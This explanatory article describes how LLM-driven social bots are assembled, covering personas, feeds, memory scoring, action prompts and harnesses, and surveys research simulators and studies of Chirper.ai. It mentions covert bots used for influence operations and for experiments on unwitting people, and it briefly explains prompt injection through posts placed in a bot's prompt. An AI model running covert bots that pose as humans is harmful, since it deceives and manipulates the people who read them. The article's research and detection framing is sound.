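# How LLM-driven social bots are built, and how closely they resemble human users

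## What an LLM-driven social bot is made of

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. The software may only like posts with a certain hashtag, or it may handle all of the account's public activity, from writing the profile to arguing with strangers. In an LLM-driven social bot, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes the text, chooses the actions, or does both.

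The term "social bot" is older than LLM-driven bots, and researchers have never quite agreed on what it means. In 2011 the one-word "socialbot" meant an automated account with a made-up identity. The two-word form then spread to many kinds of automation, as *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) recounts. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defined a social bot as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". This became the standard definition, but read strictly, it excludes accounts that openly present themselves as bots. *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) counts any account that software predominantly controls, whatever the operator's purpose, though it adds that the literature reports malicious uses far more often than legitimate ones. Nobody has a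 good rule for how much software control counts as "predominantly", and *Exploring social bots* (2024) calls the threshold complex to establish. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) uses a separate term, "cyborg", for accounts that a person runs at some times and software at others.

The broad definition suits LLM-driven accounts best, because the same construction can serve honest and dishonest purposes. Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from simulations, in which every user is a bot and the public is not involved. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) uses 20,000 artificial users to study how get-out-the-vote messages spread. *BotVerse* (2026) describes a similar closed environment for large groups of agents. Other bots operate in public and are labelled as bots. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer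 Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites the scripted account RemindMeTweets as a helpful example, which sent people a reminder of a post after a set time. Its best-known LLM-driven counterpart is @grok, the official account of the Grok model on X, which users call into a thread by name. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 182,707 threads involving that account from seven months of 2025. Covert bots, whose operators conceal the automation, are used for spam, influence operations (organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them) and experiments on people who do not know they are talking to software.

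### From scripts to language models

*Demystifying Social Bots* (Assenmacher et al., 2020) lists what any social bot needs as a profile on the platform, a way for software to act through that profile, and an algorithm that sets the behaviour. A language model changes only the algorithm. The software usually acts through the platform's application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs send commands, or else it remote-controls the app or a browser.

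In a scripted bot, the third part is a set of fixed rules. Assenmacher et al. gathered descriptions of 45,018 bot-related code projects that programmers had shared online between 2008 and 2019. One simple bot tweeted the lines of a text file, and another posted random pictures from a folder. Several that advertised machine learning used preset rules to pick from a pool of messages written by people. Some did try to generate text, for instance with Markov chains, which pick each word based on the one before it, but the results often made no sense. Of the 30 projects the team examined closely, none contained code for a bot that acted intelligently in any meaningful way.

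A language model lets a social bot write new text for each post, based on what the post says. A rule-based bot can detect the word "vaccine", but it cannot tell whether the post is a joke, and it sends the same reply every time. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts predefined scripts with contextual, personalised content.

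Using an LLM also changes the operator's job. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, point out that traditional bots need complex rules and strict roles, with some accounts at the core of a network and others at its edge, whereas an LLM-driven bot can start from a simple instruction. On Chirper.ai, the bot-only network they studied, the user writes only a description of the character. Such systems still have rules, some written in ordinary English and the rest in the program around the model.

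### Why the program must supply the past

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Given some text, called the prompt, it produces a likely continuation one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Operators usually divide the prompt into a fixed system prompt, which sets the bot's role and rules, and material that changes each time, such as a post to answer.

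Training stores a good deal of general knowledge in the model's numerical parameters. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this parametric memory. Anything else the model uses has to be in its context window, which is the text available to it while it generates an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this to working memory. The context window of Anthropic's current models holds up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

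The language model behind a social bot retains nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Suppose a program asks a model to write a post on Monday and to answer a comment on that post on Tuesday. Unless Tuesday's request includes the text from Monday, the model has no record of having posted, and no name or opinions to keep consistent. Providers offer to store a conversation and resupply it automatically, which saves the programmer some work, but the model still has to process the earlier text again, and OpenAI bills for it again as input.

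An account's persona is stored in the operator's files, so an operator can put a thousand personas on one base model (the language model that powers an account), or swap the base model and keep the persona. The operator can change an account's politics by editing a text field.

Even with a context window of a million tokens, there are two reasons not to include an account's entire history in every prompt. The first is that longer prompts cost more. Shirani and Bayati, who made more than three million model calls, kept prompts short by giving each returning agent only a concise summary of its recent past. The second is that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills up, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. Much of the design of an LLM-driven bot therefore consists of deciding what to include at each step.

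### The four inputs

A fully equipped bot gets a persona, a view of the platform, a memory of its own past, and an action prompt.

The persona describes who the account is supposed to be. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a simulation of how personality affects polarisation, gives the example of Alex, a 34-year-old nurse who writes casual posts of at most 60 words, is curious and imaginative, is neither considerate nor trusting, and is about average in everything else. Shirani and Bayati take each agent's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours from US census records, then add interests, close friends and a political stance. *PolicySim* (2026), a sandbox for testing platform policies, uses a model to condense a real user's old tweets into a profile of their likely identity, main interests, posting style and habits of interaction.

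How much description a bot needs is open to debate. Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that a bare label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to guide behaviour in a concrete situation. They propose splitting the description into a stable core of traits, values and lasting commitments, and a changing state that tracks current relationships and priorities. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these ideas, but the split is useful because the core can stay in the system prompt while the program updates the state at every call.

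The bot's view of the platform takes two forms. The feed is the set of posts the account is shown now, and the browsing history is the record of posts it was shown or read at earlier steps. In Shirani and Bayati's simulator, the feed holds up to five posts, each with some details about its author, a note on whether the agent follows that author, counts of likes and replies from people the agent follows, and one sample reply. The program also records what each agent has seen, but uses this mainly to choose posts it hasn't seen. From earlier sessions, the prompt includes only the few posts the agent reacted to last time. A bot with a feed but no browsing history is less realistic because the posts it saw earlier can't affect how it responds to the next one. A person who has scrolled past forty angry posts about a train strike reads the next one in a mood shaped by the others.

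Many deployed bots see only the single post they answer. The program finds a post, pastes it into the prompt and asks the model for a reply. Researchers often test models under similar conditions. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), for example, the models wrote replies without the full conversation that the human users could see. If such a reply misses a running joke or repeats a point made earlier in the thread, the cause may be the limited input rather than the model.

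All of this platform text comes from other people and sits in the same prompt as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone writes a post so that the model treats it as an instruction.

Memory is stored material about the account's past, including its posts, which the program selects or summarises and puts back into the prompt. The simplest version is a list of the account's last few actions. *PolicySim* has the model summarise short-term memories into a long-term one. *BotVerse* scores memories to decide which to keep available, instead of dropping the oldest. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), a framework for simulated conversations, divides memory into past conversations, facts about the other agents, and opinions, which record only the stance that resulted from an exchange. An account with no memory of its own posts can contradict what it wrote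 the day before, but if its memory is too literal, it may keep returning to the same few subjects because they are always in the prompt.

The action prompt comes last. It lists what the account may do and fixes the format of the answer. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* the model must choose exactly one of six options: post, reply, like, follow, unfollow or pass. The option to pass is important because most people who read a post do nothing about it, and a bot without that option has to react every time. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) has a shorter list of actions: posting, commenting, and opening a full thread before deciding whether to join in.

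Action prompts often include behavioural advice too. Shirani and Bayati instruct their agents to strongly prefer likes over replies, and to engage more with posts near the top of the feed or from authors they follow. These instructions are sensible approximations of how people behave, but when the agents like far more than they reply, at least some of that pattern comes from the prompt.

### The answer, and the code that carries it out

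A language model produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text.

A social bot's program typically asks the model to answer in a few labelled fields, often in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read reliably. Shirani and Bayati ask for one entry per post, with the post's number, one of the words "nothing", "like" or "reply", the text of any reply, and a decision on whether to follow or unfollow the author. Before acting on the answer, the program can check that the numbered post exists, that the action is on the permitted list, and that any reply contains text. If the answer passes, the program carries it out, through the platform's API on a real network or by updating a database in a simulation. A program that skips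 the check will publish whatever the model returns, even a refusal.

An agent turn is one cycle in which the program builds the prompt, the model selects an action, and the program executes it. An account's visible activity comes from a long series of these turns, and the program keeps records between them that link each turn to the next.

### Three degrees of automation

Accounts that people lump together as "AI bots" differ a great deal in how much the model decides.

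At the lowest degree of automation, the model writes and a person posts. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested an open version of this, in which a model drafts three replies for a human user, one agreeing with the post, one neutral and one disagreeing. An influence operation can work the same way, with staff pasting generated comments into accounts they run by hand. Such an account may not strictly be a social bot, since no software operates it, but its text can be the same as a bot's.

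At the next degree, the model writes the posts and a script controls when the account acts. The trigger may be a clock, a keyword or a mention of the account's name. Automated posting long predates automated writing. *Social Bots* (2017) describes an experiment in which people devised the messages and the bots only distributed them. Adding a language model to such a system automates the one step that still needed a person. The model doesn't choose which posts to answer, so the account will reply to things that most people would ignore.

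At the highest degree, the model also chooses the action, including whether to do anything. Chirper.ai and many of the simulators work this way, though designs can mix the degrees. In Shirani and Bayati's system, the model picks likes, replies and follows, while a random draw decides which agents write new posts. Even at the highest degree, the program controls what the model is shown, which actions are available and, normally, when a turn begins. In Shirani and Bayati's system, the model partly controls this timing too. It gives a next login time for each agent, which the program randomly moves earlier or later.

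## One agent turn in a research simulator

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, by Dani Roytburg and Daphne Ippolito of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a small simulated discussion forum where language models run every account. Roytburg and Ippolito built it to find out whether an account's popularity depends more on its persona or on its base model. The paper includes the system prompt, a sample persona, a sample feed and an outline of the code, which is enough to follow one agent turn from start to finish.

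Engineers call the program that builds the prompt and handles the answer a harness, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term. In this simulator, the harness also schedules the agents' turns. A run has 100 steps, and at each step every agent has a 30% chance of getting a turn, so about six agents act per step in a network of 20. They can't see what the others write during the same step, because the harness updates the forum only when the next step begins. Every agent has to publish one post before the first step. Otherwise, the first agent to post would collect comments simply because there were no other posts to comment on.

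### What goes into the prompt

The system prompt gives the account's name, its bio and up to five of its earlier posts, at about 500 characters each, all taken from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It then lists the permitted actions and includes an instruction to write one post or comment per turn. It does not name the base model.

The sample persona is Clawd_Clawd1984. Its bio describes an autonomous agent that works for someone named Dorian and specialises in security audits, code optimisation and market tips. In one old post, the account is enthusiastic about proposed changes to Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run programs. In another, it reports cutting the fees for running such a program by 12%. The prompt contains no separate description of the account's style, so the model has to infer it from the old posts.

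The harness puts everything else in a second message, which it regenerates every turn. This message opens with a recap of the agent's recent activity. In the published example, the recap first lists the accounts the agent has interacted with most. The top account is u12, with five comments sent and three received. Next come two of the agent's own posts, each with its number of comments and the first words of some replies, and then a comment the agent wrote on someone else's post, with the reply it got. The recap ends with a request to take a different angle this time, presumably because a model that has just reread its own posts is likely to write a similar one.

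A one-line persona reminder follows, built from the account's name and bio. The feed comes last. In the published example it looks like this, with one post from a frequent contact placed above the general feed:

| Post | Author | Text shown to the agent | Has comments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (frequent contact) | AgentEcoBuilder | "Decentralized carbon-credit tokenization…" | Yes |
| 23 | RosaBot | "Curious about the interplay between recursive proofs and federated…" | Yes |
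| 19 | MoItbot | "NFT liquidity pools and the hidden AMM instabilities…" | No |
| 14 | Requin | "Ocean current simulations as a metaphor for consensus propagation…" | Yes |
| 6 | MusonAgent | "Benchmarking cross-chain bridges: where does latency actually live?" | No |
| 3 | jingxun | "…context compression: why smaller windows lose long-range…" | Yes |

The agent can see whether a post has comments, but not how many. A heading above the general feed contains an instruction to pick what fits the agent's own angle, "not the most-commented". The harness leaves out posts the agent has already commented on, since those can appear in the recap. The message ends with a request for one sentence of reasoning and then an action.

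### From prompt to action

The model can create a post, create a comment, or read a post in full. Suppose it chooses to read post 23, on recursive proofs. The harness fetches the post with its comment thread, adds both to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then writes a comment, perhaps addressed to someone in the thread. The harness saves the comment, adds a link from Clawd_Clawd1984 to the account it answered, and ends the turn. The comment will appear in RosaBot's recap when RosaBot next has a turn.

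A model can also respond incorrectly, for instance by writing a paragraph of opinion without calling any tool. The harness then sends a reminder that lists the permitted tools. It allows six attempts per turn, and if none produces a post or comment, the turn ends without changing the forum.

Roytburg and Ippolito's list of actions has no option to do nothing. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the simulator they adapted, offers 21 actions, including muting an account, undoing a dislike and doing nothing. *PolicySim* lets an agent combine several actions in one answer, such as reposting a message and following its sender. In Roytburg and Ippolito's version, agents are silent mainly because the random draw did not select them. This simplification is reasonable for a study of who attracts comments, but it would be a poor basis for claims about how often people join a discussion.

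### Ranking the feed

The harness decides which posts an agent sees by giving each one a score, adapted from a formula that Reddit once used for its front page:

s = sign(v) · log₁₀(max(|v|, 1)) + (t − t₀)/800

Here t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is the same fixed date for every post, so it doesn't affect the order. The number v is the post's likes minus its dislikes. Agents in this simulator can't like posts themselves. The harness adds a like when a post receives new comments, so in practice v measures comments.

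The logarithm makes early comments count for much more than late ones. A post with one comment gets log₁₀(1) = 0 points for popularity, and a post with ten gets log₁₀(10) = 1. Being 800 seconds newer also adds one point (800/800 = 1), so going from one comment to ten offsets a little over 13 minutes of age. To offset another 800 seconds, the post needs 100 comments in total.

OASIS divides by 45,000 instead of 800, so the same tenfold increase is worth twelve and a half hours. Roytburg and Ippolito chose 800 so that a post attracting about half a comment per step would stay competitive in their short runs.

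If every agent saw the feed in this order, they would all find the same posts at the top, comment on them and push them higher. Language models may be especially prone to this. Yang and colleagues used agents to repeat a well-known experiment on human users, in which some comments start with one like, some with one dislike and some with neither. A first like had about the same effect on agents as on people. After a first dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes or hold back their likes, whereas people were more inclined to vote the comment back up. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the result helps explain why Roytburg and Ippolito hid the comment counts.

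They also added random noise to the ranking. For each agent and each post, the harness draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), multiplies it by 5 and adds it to the score. The agent sees the 20 posts with the highest totals. A post that leads another by d points before the noise is added has a 1/(1 + e^(−d/5)) chance of ranking above it, which is about 55% for a one-point lead and 73% for a five-point lead. So having ten times as many comments only slightly improves a post's chance of ranking above another, and two agents acting in the same step usually see different selections.

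### Choosing what to remember

The recap is a simple form of memory. It shows the agent's latest posts and comments and counts its most frequent partners, without selecting past events by their current relevance.

Most systems that do attempt this descend from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 characters lived in a simulated village called Smallville. Each character had a memory stream, a running list of short sentences about what it had seen and done. Before each decision, the program scored every entry on three things and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

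score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of village time since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The program had the model rate each event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happened. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out got an 8. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the present situation. The program computed it by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then rescaled the three scores to run from 0 to 1 and weighted them equally.

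The program also had the model draw conclusions from an agent's memories, a step called reflection. This happened two or three times a day, whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150. The model generated a few general questions about the latest 100 memories, retrieved memories relevant to those questions and generated inferences from them. In one example, a student called Klaus had to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflection he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew, while with reflection he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Roytburg and Ippolito's recap could similarly favour acquaintances like Wolfgang, because it ranks an agent's relationships only by the number of interactions.

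*Generative Agents* used the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, whose context window was too small for a full memory stream. Context windows are far larger now, but most retrieval-based memory systems still use the same scoring rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

*BotVerse* has a shorter version:

S = α·recency + β·importance

Recency falls exponentially as a post gets older. Importance comes from the post's likes and reposts, so it needs no extra model call. The researcher sets the weights, α for recency and β for importance. Suppose both are 0.5 and the agent has seen two posts. The older, popular one has a recency of 0.3 and an importance of 0.9, and the new one has a recency of 0.9 and an importance of 0.2. The older post scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60 and the new one scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so the older post comes first. If the weights add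 up to 1, any α above about 0.54 reverses the order.

*BotVerse* measures importance by popularity, so a viral post is important to every agent that saw it, whereas in Smallville a memory could be important to one character and trivial to everyone else. The *BotVerse* formula also has no term for relevance, so it doesn't favour posts about an agent's own interests. A nurse and a football fan with the same feed would remember the same things. That may be realistic for a big news story, but it would make a population of bots more uniform than their personas suggest.

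*PolicySim* relies more on the model. When a post arrives, the model reads it together with the account's profile and the previous memory, and notes down the key part. This note is a short-term memory (very short posts skip the step and go in as they are). When the agent needs its past, the program draws notes at random from the pool, with probabilities proportional to

e^(−λΔt) × similarity

where Δt is the age of the note and similarity compares its meaning with the current post. The model then summarises the notes drawn into a long-term memory. *PolicySim* sets λ to 1, so if age counts in simulation rounds, a note three rounds old has about a twentieth of the chance of an equally relevant fresh one. It can still come up, however, whereas a system that always takes the top scores may never retrieve it.

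Because the profile influences what the model writes down, two *PolicySim* agents can store different memories of the same post. The profile also seems to make agents more consistent. Without it, they recognised their own posts only 27% of the time, compared with 56% for the full system, though both figures varied widely. This design requires extra model calls, and the model may drop or distort a detail each time it writes a summary. The recap in Roytburg and Ippolito's simulator quotes the agent's own words, so it can omit details but not distort them.

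### Does the model or the persona attract the comments?

Roytburg and Ippolito ran their forum 214 times with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Gemma 4 31B from Google, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B and Magistral Small. All are small by the standards of late 2026. Of these runs, 100 had 20 agents split between two models, 90 had 30 agents split among three, and 24 had 40 agents split among four. The researchers rotated the models across the personas, so the same persona used gpt-oss in one run and Magistral in another. This makes it possible to tell whether an agent is popular because of its persona or its model.

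To measure preferences between models, they defined excess engagement, H. It compares the share of all comments that agents of model X wrote to agents of model Y with the share expected by chance:

H = observed share / expected share − 1

If ten agents run X and ten run Y, half of all comments should come from X agents by chance. An agent's comments on its own posts don't count, so each X agent has 19 possible targets, ten of which run Y. The expected share of comments from X to Y is therefore 10/20 × 10/19 = 0.263. If the observed share is 0.342, then H = 0.342/0.263 − 1 = 0.30, or 30% more than chance.

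The measure's weakness is that it assumes every group comments equally often. If X agents write twice as many comments as Y agents and choose their targets at random, H from X to Y is still about 0.33. But differences in how often groups comment can't explain why gpt-oss got more comments than expected by chance from every group. Its average H was +0.39. It was the most-commented model in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it, and received 1.42 times its proportional share of the comments. Magistral got fewer comments than expected by chance from all four other models. With the other assignments held fixed, the same persona drew 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss played it and 8.9 when Magistral did.

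Magistral's last place depended on which other models were in the run. Gemma came last in 30 of the 39 additional four-model runs that included it.

The table shows the main result, which is how much of the variance in comments per post could be explained by an agent's base model alone, or by its persona alone. Variance measures how much the agents differ from one another.

| Models in the mix | Explained by base model | Explained by persona |
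|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

With two models, the gap is too small to mean much, and model and persona each explained about 7% when the researchers tested the predictions on data they had held back. With four models, the gap is real, as the base model explained 32% on held-back data, while predictions from the persona were worse than guessing the average.

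Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the base model matters more as a network becomes more mixed, but part of the rise may come from having gpt-oss, the most popular model, in every four-model run. Only 40 of the 100 two-model runs included gpt-oss, compared with all 24 four-model runs, and whether an agent ran on it accounted for 28.8 of the 31.7 points. The number of agents also grew with the number of models.

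A rule in the harness also affected the outcome. It stops a model's agents from posting while that model's share of all posts is more than five percentage points above its share of the agents. Real platforms have no such rule. When the researchers switched the rule off, GLM-4 wrote between 74% and 83% of the posts, and in a three-model mix H towards gpt-oss dropped from +0.27 to −0.52. So gpt-oss gets more comments per post, but a model that posts much more often can get more attention in total.

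The other is the noise in the feed. Without noise, Qwen's preference for gpt-oss disappeared (H = −0.03). With four times the usual noise, it rose from +0.19 to +0.35. That is good evidence that the ranking didn't create gpt-oss's popularity, since the preference was strongest when the ranking mattered least.

Since no agent knew which model another agent ran on, the difference had to come from the posts. Those from gpt-oss were longer, and adjusting for length cut its lead by about half. Vocabulary also contributed. Roytburg and Ippolito trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments, and it identified the base model behind a single text 92% of the time. Typical phrases included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" for GLM-4, "stop trying" for Gemma, and "audit trail" and "merkle root" (a cryptography term) for gpt-oss. The gpt-oss phrases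 may have helped on a forum where so many of the personas talk about blockchains.

A second classifier identified the persona 33% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the figure for models, because there were 43 personas to choose from and only five models. Random guessing would find the right persona 2.3% of the time, so the personas clearly affected the posts. With all of an agent's posts at once, accuracy rose to 73% for the persona and was 80% for the model. A tool that picks up only style could still identify the model but could no longer identify most of the personas. The persona apparently determines an account's topics, and the base model its writing style.

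The same five language models wrote all of the comments in this experiment, so the study shows which posts models choose to answer. People might well prefer a blunt two-line post to a long one full of cryptographic terms, but these runs can't show whether they do.

### Swapping personas and memories

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) found that persona and memory both have a large effect on how an agent behaves, which seems at first to contradict these results. The 50 agents in their simulation all run on the same Qwen model and can use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. They have no assigned goal, can stop without writing anything, and decide what to save to memory.

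To separate the effects of persona and memory, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and saved copies of all the agents at regular intervals. They gave the authoritarian's memory to copies of 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also combined the authoritarian persona with the memories of ordinary agents. Each copy then did 40 tasks outside the running world, which produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

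On a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the authoritarian agent at its most extreme, an unmodified ordinary agent scored around 0.19 and the unmodified authoritarian 0.90. Ordinary agents given the authoritarian's memory averaged 0.60, and agents with the authoritarian persona and an ordinary memory averaged 0.57. Swapping either the memory or the persona therefore moved an ordinary agent slightly more than half of the way towards the authoritarian, and memory had a very slightly larger effect.

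The near tie is not very surprising, because agents write their own memories. The authoritarian agent's memory consists of notes written by an authoritarian, so swapping memories also transfers some of the persona. All 20 pairs also used the same donor, which the researchers had chosen for being extreme. A swap between two milder personas might well produce a different balance.

Alisch and colleagues also tried swaps inside the running world, this time moving the conversation history along with the memory. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history took no action on any platform for 24 hours, while an untouched copy of the same agent took 49 actions. In another swap, an agent that received the memory and history of a very active account sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 when left alone. Swapping only that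 pair's personas changed how active the agents were, but they kept using the same channels and reasoned in much the same way. The evidence comes from only six swapped positions in one world, but the effects are large.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Roytburg and Ippolito measured how many comments an agent received, which depends on everyone else's tastes, while Alisch and colleagues measured the agent's own behaviour. If a new persona made Clawd_Clawd1984 post about sports cars instead of security audits, its behaviour would be very different, but it might get just as many comments.

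The studies also varied different things. Every agent in the swap experiment ran on the same base model, so the experiment could not detect an effect of the model. How much of the variance a persona explains also depends on how different the personas are. Roytburg and Ippolito drew theirs from a single website, where many accounts share the same interests, while the swap experiment compared ordinary agents with an authoritarian chosen to stand out.

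When researchers change the base model, the agent's behaviour changes too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put four agents with identical settings but different base models on a social platform, and they differed substantially on everything measured. There was only one agent per model, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Alisch and colleagues have stronger evidence from whole populations. Their Qwen agents each kept up regular contact with about three others. In a single run with the same personas on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents kept up contact with 39 of 49 possible partners. An account moved to a new base model can behave very differently even if the operator keeps its persona and memory files unchanged.

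## Chirper.ai: accounts run from a short self-description

Researchers built the simulators described so far for their own experiments. Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023, was a website modelled on Twitter and open to the public. People couldn't post there themselves and could take part only by creating an AI account, according to Boing Boing's *chirper is a social network for artificial intelligences* (2023).

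Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* that the language model expands the creator's short description of a character into a backstory and a profile. The model then decides every post, follow, like and comment in response to the platform's preset prompts. Creators mostly watch, although Zhu and colleagues mention a feature for sending an account to comment on a particular post.

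### One turn on Chirper

*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024), a study of the platform's first 28 days, describes it in the most detail. At the start of a turn, the program retrieves relevant parts of the character's biography and past activity from a database and puts them in the prompt. It then instructs the model to act as the character and either write a post or use a tool. The tools can search the internet, find posts on a subject, or list trending posts, posts that mention the account, or posts from accounts it follows.

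The program then assembles a feed of 20 posts, drawn at random from a pool with up to ten posts from each of five sources: the account's own search, mentions of the account, accounts it follows, popular posts and random posts. The model must choose one to three of these posts to react to. For each one, it can like or dislike the post, follow or unfollow the author, or mention the author in a new post, and it writes a short "thought" to go with the decision.

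Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) add in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* that the system prompt instructs each agent to pursue its own goals and treat the platform as a social environment. They describe each agent's memory as a light text summary that lets it recall whether past encounters with another account went well or badly, but not what either of them wrote.

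Chirper.ai's base model changed during 2023, which makes it harder to interpret any change in the agents' behaviour over that year. In May, the developers told Li and colleagues that the platform ran on ChatGPT (here, GPT-3.5). According to Fadaei and colleagues, it moved to open models around July. They also name Claude 3.7 as the main model of 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic didn't release it until 2025. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) attribute 48% of the platform's content to Nous-Capybara (an open model with 34 billion parameters), 34.7% to GPT-3.5 and only 0.3% to GPT-4.

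### The Masquerade-23 dataset

Li and colleagues carried out the first large study of Chirper, with the developers' permission. The site had no API for researchers, so the team wrote a program to collect its public pages between April and June 2023. They first collected 544,619 posts from 36,762 accounts across the whole platform, nearly all of them in the English and Chinese sections. They then collected the full history of 32,232 accounts, with about 1.9 million posts and half a million other actions. They published both sets as Masquerade-23. The download page, *A LLMs-driven social bots dataset collected from Chirper.ai* (2023), carries a warning that the researchers left in the extremist and racist posts.

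The team wanted to know how repetitive each account was. They converted every post into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of posts by the same account. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. An account's content similarity is the average over all pairs:

content similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs / number of pairs

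An account with n posts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of posts. If an account has three posts, and the pairs have similarities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.46, its content similarity is their average, (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.46)/3 = 0.453. This is also the average content similarity for the whole platform.

A second measure compared posts with profiles. The researchers had a model extract five keywords from each text and counted the posts that shared at least one keyword with the account's self-description. For comparison, they applied both measures to human accounts and older bots from TwiBot-20, a collection of Twitter data from 2020.

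| | Chirper accounts | Human accounts | Older bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average content similarity | 0.453 | 0.321 | 0.305 |
| Posts that repeat a profile keyword | 58.36% | 10.15% | 33.28% |

This way of prompting could easily produce both results. Suppose a creator describes a retired sailor in Lisbon who loves cats and jazz. The model receives that description each time it writes a post, and a language model is more likely to use words and subjects that are already in its prompt. When the feed is quiet, the prompt contains few subjects besides sailing, Lisbon, cats and jazz. The account's memory of its own posts reinforces this. A real retired sailor doesn't reread his profile before posting, and may well write about something it doesn't mention, such as a late bus.

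Li and colleagues proposed an explanation like this but had no access to Chirper's prompts. Hashemi and Macy later confirmed in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that every prompt on the platform reserves space for the backstory.

Persona repetition probably does not explain the whole gap, because an account can keep returning to its profile without its posts being much alike. The older bots repeated their profile keywords three times as often as people did, yet their posts were slightly less similar to one another than people's posts. The rest of the gap may come from the base model's writing style.

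The comparison is also rough because it sets Chirper bots from 2023 against Twitter users from 2020. Twitter profiles are often a joke or a few words long, which leaves little to repeat. GPT-3.5 was also weak by today's standards, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current bots.

### A comparison with Mastodon

Zhu and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, between Chirper and the largest server of Mastodon, a network of independently run sites that works much like Twitter. They collected 65,856 Chirper accounts, with 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments, and 16 million Mastodon posts spanning all of 2024. The paper's abstract gives the number of Mastodon users as over 117,000, but its data section gives 177,355. Mastodon lets accounts label themselves as bots, so the researchers could separate most of the automated accounts from the human ones.

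| | Chirper | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of posts up to 80 tokens (Mastodon: humans only) | 42 tokens | 30 tokens |
| Posts with emojis | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Average share of an account's posts that disclose personal details (Mastodon: humans only) | 42% | 23% |

Many of the mentions on Chirper were of accounts that did not exist. The researchers found 232,858 mentions of accounts that were not in their dataset, and when they looked these accounts up, 99.83% did not exist. The paper's summary overstates the problem by applying that percentage to all mentions, including those of accounts already in the dataset. Some of the false names were long strings of random characters. Others were real names run together with the next word in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, which is more of a formatting error than an invention. A program that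 checked each name before publishing would have caught both.

Consistent with the earlier keyword result, agents whose descriptions gave an age, education, job or location were significantly more likely to disclose that kind of information in their posts. Chirper accounts spread their disclosures less evenly across kinds of detail than people did. They wrote about health more often than people on Mastodon and about work less often, and they hardly ever gave an age.

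### Drifting away from the description

Li and colleagues studied accounts that were at most three months old. Hashemi and Macy followed 32,000 English-language agents and 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024, and found that posts resembled the backstory less the longer an agent had been active. One of their measures, the share of a post's words that also appear in the backstory, is similar to Li and colleagues' keyword count. So the 58% figure applies to new accounts, and the persona appears to influence an account's topics less over time, even though every prompt still includes the description.

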